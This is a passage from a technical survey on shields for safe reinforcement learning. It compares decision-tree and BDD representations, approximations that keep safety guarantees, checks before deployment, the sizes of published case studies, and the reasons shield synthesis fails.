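Brorholt and colleagues write that earlier work on decision trees focuses on approximate representations, but dtControl's standard setting reproduces every entry of the table, as *dtControl 2.0* explicitly states. *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis* (2018) also requires a tree to represent the entire strategy without error. By contrast, *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) builds trees for strategies that are only within ε of the optimum.

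*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) combines decision trees with BDDs. The method treats each test in a dtControl tree as a Boolean variable, puts the tests in a fixed order and merges identical parts. It then reorders the tests and deletes contradictory branches, such as one that requires a temperature to be both at most 19 and above 20.

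The table shows the number of tests for six controllers that, like pre-shields, can list several actions per state. The BDDs have sets of actions at their leaves. The last column shows the results of *dtControl 2.0* when it may discard allowed actions. Its node counts have been converted to numbers of tests.

| Controller | States | BDD | Exact tree | Predicate diagram | Tree with actions discarded |
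|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 271 | 197 | 126 | 126 | 3 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 | 3 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,348 | 3,169 | 3,158 | 61 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 2,115 | 493 | 476 | 1 |
| DC-DC converter | 593,089 | 814 | 135 | 135 | 2 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 4,522 | 6,286 | 2,350 | 48 |

Neither BDDs nor exact trees are always smaller. In the 2020 experiments, a controller for a truck with a trailer had 1.4 million states, and its exact tree had 338,389 nodes, compared with 10,574 for the BDD. The BDD programs failed to encode the converter's controller within three hours, but Chakraborty and colleagues later represented it with 814 nodes. An engineer should therefore try both forms, and more than one BDD library, before concluding that a shield doesn't compress.

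The predicate diagrams are exact only for the states in the original table. The last reduction step changes the answers for other states wherever this makes the diagram smaller. If a sensor fault produces a state outside the table, the diagram still returns a normal-looking list of actions, so the shield needs a separate check for such states.

Better tests can shrink a tree without changing its output. An engineer can supply formulas from the physics of the system, and *dtControl 2.0* fits their coefficients. For cruise control, formulas based on the equations of motion reduced the tree from 987 nodes, including leaves, to 11 without losing any allowed actions. In the car game, the single test d ≥ 2.5 · min(v, 2) + 1.5 is enough to decide whether a car in the winning region may accelerate.

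### Approximations that keep the guarantee

A smaller tree that changes some answers may still be safe if the changes only block actions. In the program for the car game, replacing the last line with "return BRAKE" removes a test and blocks acceleration in two states where it was safe. The car can then never accelerate from speed 2 to speed 3, but the safety guarantee holds. Replacing the line with "return BOTH" removes the same test but allows the car to accelerate at a gap of 4 and speed 2, which can make a crash unavoidable.

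Ordinary machine learning does not distinguish between these errors. A tree that labels each leaf by majority vote could allow an action that is safe in 999 of a leaf's states and fatal in one. It would be 99.9% accurate on that leaf, but an agent seeking reward might visit the one state where the action is fatal.

In *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) avoid this by allowing an action in a leaf only if it is safe in every state of that leaf. They stop splitting early or merge leaves only where some common action remains. This works on a shield because it usually allows several actions per state. A finished strategy has only one, so merging two states with different actions would give one of them the wrong action. The researchers therefore prune the shield before the agent learns. In their cruise-control example, a tree with 2,713 nodes exactly represented a learned strategy with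 almost 6 million entries. When they pruned the shield before learning, the resulting strategy had 1,247 nodes but kept a larger distance to the car in front.

Discarding too many actions can produce a tree that is safe but leaves the agent nothing useful to learn. The one-test tree for cruise control in the table above only lets the car slow down until it reaches its minimum speed. The equivalent in the car game is a tree with no tests that always returns "brake".

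Neural networks can compress a controller further. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) reports that its method cuts memory use at deployment by a factor of about 7,130 on average and up to 31,800, compared with a method that stores the full transition system. For a shield, an engineer would have to compare the network's output with every table entry and store a correction wherever the network allows an unsafe action.

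### The size of tree-shaped shields

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used trees to make shields easier to understand. They argue that a single tree for a shield is often too large to read because a shield can allow many combinations of actions. Five actions, for example, have 31 non-empty combinations, each of which may need its own leaves.

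Their solution is a hierarchy of trees. A Level 1 tree sorts states into four classes: safe (all actions are allowed), critical (some are), dangerous (none meets the risk threshold) and unsafe (the rule is already broken). For a critical or dangerous leaf, a Level 2 tree shows which actions the shield allows. If the user asks why an action is blocked, the program lists likely sequences of events leading from that action to a violation.

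The researchers computed the shields with Tempest and the trees with dtControl, and measured tree size in nodes. The Level 2 column gives averages over all Level 2 trees for each environment.

| Environment | Table entries | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speeds | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speeds | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
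| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, slippery | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

(For the largest highway model, the appendix gives slightly different sizes: just under 70 nodes at Level 1 and an average of 36 at Level 2.)

The single trees in this table are 28 to 464 times smaller than the shield, while the abstract describes the trees as several orders of magnitude smaller. Only the Level 1 tree for the largest model and the average Level 2 trees for the two three-lane models are more than 1,000 times smaller, and each Level 2 tree covers only some of the states. The hierarchy makes each explanation shorter but doesn't necessarily save memory, since a complete shield needs all the Level 2 trees. The single tree is already small enough to store, since 555 nodes take up about 9 kB at 16 bytes each.

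These sizes depend on tests the user supplies, such as the distance at which a car must start braking. Rieder and colleagues note that one more test for special cases would greatly shrink the Level 1 tree for the largest highway model, but that it requires more detailed knowledge of the problem.

Irregular danger zones also make trees larger. In random frozen-lake mazes of up to 50 × 50 cells, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the area but grew when holes covered 20%. Cells between several holes became dangerous instead of critical, and the boundary between the two classes was harder to describe.

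### Checks before deployment

Every winning state must still have an allowed action after compression. With a table, a program can scan for winning states whose entry is empty, which takes less than a second for 100 MB in memory. With BDDs, the engineer computes two sets, here for games in which the agent moves first:

W(s) ∧ ¬∃a Allowed(s, a)

W(s) ∧ Allowed(s, a) ∧ ∃e ¬W(δ(s, a, e)).

The upper formula describes winning states with no allowed action, and the lower one describes allowed actions that can lead out of the winning region. Both sets must be empty. For a tree, the simplest test is to compare its output with the table entry for every state. At one microsecond per state, this takes 100 seconds for 10^8 states.

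A probabilistic shield needs a fallback for states where no action meets the threshold, so the engineer has to make sure the compressed shield still contains it. The fallback can be the least risky action or, as Rieder and colleagues mention, a fixed action such as halting.

Pranger and Könighofer have the user write the function that translates each observation into a model state, so finding the right state depends on that function being correct. The tree can also introduce rounding errors. A learning program may place a threshold halfway between two stored values, so that "d < 2" becomes "d < 1.5". A measured gap of 1.7 then counts as 2, and a stationary car may accelerate when it should not. The shield should therefore convert measurements to model states before looking them up in the tree.

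The model state also includes the state of the specification automaton, which no sensor measures, so the shield has to update it at every step and reset it at the start of each run. An engineer can test the whole translation by replaying recorded runs and checking that each observed state is among the successors the model predicts. A mismatch means either the translation or the model is wrong.

Even in the worst case, the lookup must finish within the control period. If each memory access takes 100 nanoseconds, the 240 steps through the BDD above take 24 microseconds. That is negligible for a ball game with a decision every 0.1 seconds but too slow for a circuit that needs an answer every microsecond. dtControl can export a tree as nested if-else statements in C, so a lookup needs at most as many comparisons as the tree's longest path contains. Lookup time should be measured on the target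 device, along with the time needed to translate observations, which may take longer than the lookup itself.

A tree small enough to read can also help people find errors in the model. In their 2020 paper, Ashok and colleagues noticed that a compressed cruise-control strategy made the car slow down when the car in front was far away. The tree represented the strategy correctly, and the behaviour came from a bug in the model.

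## How large the published case studies are and where synthesis fails

Scalability is usually reported as a number of states, but that number can refer to different things: the full environment, the smaller model that contains only what matters for safety, the reachable part of that model, or the pieces the solver handled. The largest PAC-MAN maze of Jansen and colleagues has about 10^50 states in the full environment and 10^12 in the safety model, but Storm only analysed separate models of roughly a million states at most.

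In November 2025, Könighofer and colleagues wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that state-of-the-art shielding can handle environments with billions of states, citing the final version of the PAC-MAN study. The maze's safety model is larger than that, but any model Storm had to hold at once was at least a thousand times smaller than the claimed figure. Even if each of the 269,426 calls had covered a million states, the total would have been 2.7 × 10^11, about a quarter of the safety model, and would have included many repeats. The claim is correct about the environment, but it is no reason to expect a solver to accept a model with billions of states.

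The size of a case study also means little unless the reader knows what the shield guarantees. The PAC-MAN shield only limited risk over ten steps, and in the largest maze the ghosts still caught the avatar in almost every episode. An absolute shield for a much smaller game would have ruled out capture if the avatar had started in a winning state.

A small change in the permitted risk can change what the agent does. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone flies among buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. They computed shields with a horizon of 20 steps. With a risk threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and collected more reward than without a shield. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly around them, which lowered its final reward.

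### Grid worlds, a car and a submarine

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-4790K processor and 16 GB of memory. On a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. On a 15 × 9 grid, the robot had to avoid the walls and another agent that circled the centre, and the shield took 0.6 seconds. The researchers give no state counts and don't explain why the larger grid was faster. One possible reason is the bomb rule, which needs a counter and applied only to the smaller grid.

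In some of these tests, the robot ranked three actions instead of choosing one, and the shield executed the first safe one. The robot could then learn from each rejected action as well as the executed one. On the larger grid, the only agent to find the best path was one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones.

In the third test, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a 480 × 480 pixel area, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by up to 7.5 degrees. A full model with 48 headings at each pixel would have about 11 million states. The shield used only information about which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and it took 2 seconds to compute. Such a coarse model can work because the car's tightest turning circle has a radius of about 23 pixels, which leaves it room to turn away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one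 was still crashing at the end of training.

Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent that learns the Atari game Seaquest, in which it steers a submarine, from screen images. The shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. It enforced two rules: the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent never broke either rule and scored as well as it did without a shield. But neither rule concerns the enemies that can destroy the submarine, so the shield covers a small part of what can go wrong. The paper gives no synthesis time for this shield.

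"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives a state count for only one of its examples, a hot water tank whose game has 602 states. The shield for the tank took less than a second to compute. Two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, found the best policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

### Limiting the total risk of a run

Most probabilistic shields limit the risk of each action, so the total risk of a run can exceed the threshold. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use state augmentation to limit the total instead. This adds a number b to the state, the amount of risk the agent may still take. After an action, the agent divides this budget among the possible successors s' so that

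Σ P(s, a)(s') · b(s') ≤ b(s)  and  b(s') ≥ p_min(s').

The left condition keeps the average budget from growing. The right one ensures that the agent can still stay within its budget wherever it ends up. An unsafe state has p_min = 1, so its budget must always be 1.

In the four-step example from the survey by Könighofer and colleagues, each risky action fails with probability 0.1. If the run starts with a risk budget of b = 0.1, taking the risky action once uses the whole budget, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b(s') ≤ 0.1 requires b(s') = 0. The agent must then take the safe action in every remaining step. Its total risk is 10%, whereas an ordinary shield with the same threshold would allow 34%.

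The method is consistent with the counterexample by Heck and colleagues, in which the agent reaches one of two states at random and each state has a fatal action. With a total budget of 0.5, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to one state and 0 to the other before it knows which it will reach. An ordinary shield does not record this decision.

Because b enters the calculation at runtime, the solver only has to compute p_min for the original states, which helps with large models. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that earlier methods with strict guarantees often relied on linear programming, which limited their scaling. They use sound value iteration instead, so the computed risks are reliable upper bounds. However, the learning agent must handle an extra continuous input, and the guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities that affect safety.

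### Shields learned from data

If the probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate them from recorded transitions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from a fixed dataset. The user must know which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. The program replaces each unknown probability with an interval and computes the shield for the worst values in these intervals.

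The half-width of each interval is

η = √(ln(2/δ_T) / 2N),

where N is the number of times the data contain the state and action, and δ_T is the permitted error probability divided by the number of transitions in the model. Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and the intervals must all be correct with a probability of at least 90%. After 100 observations of an action, each of its probabilities is known only to within ±0.22. Reducing this to ±0.01 takes about 50,000 observations. A larger model therefore needs more data as well as more memory, mainly because there are more pairs of states and actions to observe.

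The largest test was a Pac-Man game in a 7 × 7 maze with two ghosts moving at random. Galesloot and colleagues report 118,000 states for it. This matches 49^3 = 117,649, the number of ways to place the avatar and two ghosts on 49 cells, so the figure probably includes every combination of positions. For another benchmark, made up of random models, they report 50 states in their table and 100 in their text.

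Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. In Pac-Man, for every size of dataset, the worst 1% of the policies learned with a shield did better on average than the average policy learned without one. But the formal guarantee assumes that every state has an action whose worst-case risk meets the threshold, which is 0.01 in Pac-Man. With wide intervals, many states may have no such action. The shield then allows the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies.

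*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) updates the shield while the agent learns. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and calls PRISM to compute a new shield. If the estimated range for an action's risk is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The robust shield is safer if the true risk is high, but it can stop the agent from gathering the data that would show the action is harmless.

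The agent ignores the shield when exploring. In each step, it picks a random action with probability 5%, whether or not the shield allows that action. Over 100 steps, the probability of at least one random action is 99.4%, so the method reduces accidents during training but does not rule them out. When the shield also restricted the random actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

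The environments have between 202 and 2,000 states. In "gravity", the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. In "crossroads", it chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The table shows how the trained agents performed with different horizons and a risk threshold of 0.05.

| Horizon (steps) | Gravity: average reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
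|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 0.0% |

In "crossroads", shields with a horizon of up to 75 steps gave no protection, because the agent still took the dangerous road. In "gravity", protection improved gradually, and the reward fell as protection improved. Without a shield, 99.2% of the episodes in "gravity" were unsafe.

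A longer horizon didn't help in the aircraft environment, where an agent must keep its distance from another plane and an episode lasts only 20 steps. With the standard settings, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. The researchers explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early, and the shield then keeps it on that route because there is too little data about the alternatives. They describe updating the model and shield as the most computationally demanding part of the method but give no running times.

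*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first collects data and then, in a separate stage, computes a robust shield for the learning agent.

### The studies side by side

The table lists one case from each study. For methods that split the problem, the number of states is for a single piece. "Not reported" means the study gives no figure, and a dash means the table leaves it out. The computer column shows installed memory because few studies report how much memory the synthesis used.

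| Study and case | What the number counts | States or cells | Agents or dimensions | Horizon | Solver | Time | Computer | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rungger and Zamani (2016), vehicle in SCOTS | Grid cells | 91,035 | 3 dimensions | Unlimited | BDDs | 513 s | – | Absolute at decision times, apart from numerical errors |
| Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), water tank | Whole game | 602 | 1 agent | Unlimited | Safety game | Under 1 s | 16 GB | Absolute |
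| Jansen and colleagues (2020), largest PAC-MAN maze | Model in one call | About 10^6 | 1 agent, 4 ghosts | 10 steps | Storm | 5.5 h for all calls | 16 GB | Relative risk limit per action |
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues (2021), factored shield | Positions in one 3 × 3 block | About 100 (estimate) | 2 agents | Unlimited | Slugs | Under 2 min | 16 GB | Absolute |
| Pranger and colleagues (2021), warehouse in Tempest | Whole game | 186,624 | Several robots | 14 steps | Explicit-state | – | – | Relative risk limit per action |
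| Könighofer and colleagues (2022), Snake | Model for one decision | Not reported | 2 snakes | 17 steps | Storm | Under 1 s per decision | – | Risk limit per action |
| Brorholt and colleagues (2024), platoon | One car's game | About 51,000 (estimate) | 10 cars | Unlimited | Safety game | 6.5 s | – | Absolute |
| Brorholt and colleagues (2025), ball in Coshy | Grid cells | 1,430,000 | 2 dimensions | Unlimited | Safety game with sampled transitions | 218 s | – | Statistical test |
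| Carr and colleagues (2025), Intercept, width 16 | One of 16 parts | 10,032 | Agent and robot, partly hidden | Unlimited | SAT | 4,601 s for all parts | 32 GB | Absolute while an allowed action exists |
| Galesloot and colleagues (2026), Pac-Man | Whole model | About 118,000 | 1 agent, 2 ghosts | Unlimited | Storm | – | 128 GB | Risk limit per action, with 90% confidence |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Whole model | 202 to 2,000 | 1 agent | 100 steps | PRISM | Not reported | Not reported | Estimated risk limit, which random exploration ignores |

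The vehicle in the SCOTS row also had to reach a target, so its game was not a pure safety game. In the Snake row, 17 steps is the longest horizon at which all 200 measured computations finished within a second.

### Why synthesis fails

Failures fall into five groups, and the size of the model predicts only some of them.

| Cause | Example | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out | Undivided shield for a 20 × 20 maze with hidden positions | No result after 100,000 seconds, with only 401 states |
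| Memory | PRISM-games, explicit engine, human-robot navigation | Out of memory at 17.1 million states, with a limit of 16 GB |
| Diagram growth | BDD solver on a 32-bit barrel shifter | No transition relation within 10,000 seconds |
| Grid too coarse | Pole on a cart, 20 × 20 cells | No winning cell |
| Modelling effort | Shields for learning agents in general | No shield without a model of when actions are unsafe |

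Synthesis for the maze timed out because the agent couldn't see where it was, so the solver had to work with sets of possible positions. Synthesis of the joint shield for three cars in the platoon also timed out, but because there were too many joint states. A reported time-out doesn't distinguish between these causes, and a solver stopped after three hours might have finished with another hour.

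The estimates in the second section make memory failures easier to predict. Before trying to build a model that tracks every token, Jansen and colleagues ruled it out because its size would prevent model checking for all but very small applications.

Diagram growth is harder to predict because it depends on the variable order and on how the variables are linked. Most of the evidence comes from circuit design and general games, since few of the shield studies above use diagrams. In Rungger and Zamani's comparison, the closest to shielding, BDDs slowed SCOTS but did not make it fail.

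When the grid is too coarse, the solver finishes without an error and returns an empty winning region, which is also the correct result when no controller could keep the system safe. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer can refine the grid or change the coordinates, as with the pole on the cart, and run the solver again.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. They argue that a model is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state, and that writing one was worth the effort in their experiments. They report synthesis times of a few seconds but don't say how long it took to write the models.

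An error in the model can be worse than a failed computation because nothing alerts the user to it. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognizes an obstacle.

### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table can't show which method scales best, because the problems and the timings differ. Coshy handled far more cells than there were states in the split shields for Intercept, and it took much less time. But in Coshy's ball problem the player knows the ball's exact height and speed, whereas the agent in Intercept often can't see the robot it is chasing. The times also come from different computers and cover different steps. The total for SCOTS includes building the model, and the total for PAC-MAN includes hundreds of thousands of separate calls.

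Examples with the same name can differ in size. The Pac-Man game of Galesloot and colleagues has 49 cells and two ghosts, while the largest maze of Jansen and colleagues measures 27 × 25 cells and has four ghosts. The grids for the bouncing ball range from 650 to 3.6 million cells across several papers by Brorholt and colleagues.

Few problems in the existing shared collections come from shielding. The synthesis competition provides circuits for safety games, and model-checking researchers share sets of probabilistic models, such as the 96 problems used to compare Storm's engines. These collections are suitable for comparing solvers because they specify the exact model.

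*ProSh* (2025) cites Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark suite for safe reinforcement learning, and *RECREG* (2026) cites MASA-Safe-RL, which covers single and multiple agents. Researchers can use shared environments like these to compare rewards and safety violations. To compare synthesis times, they also need a shared safety model, because two groups could shield the same environment with models of very different sizes.

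MiniGridSafe, the grid-world library by Pranger and Könighofer, generates the PRISM model together with the learning environment. Groups that used the same grids could therefore compare state counts, running times and violations directly, at least for methods that accept PRISM models.
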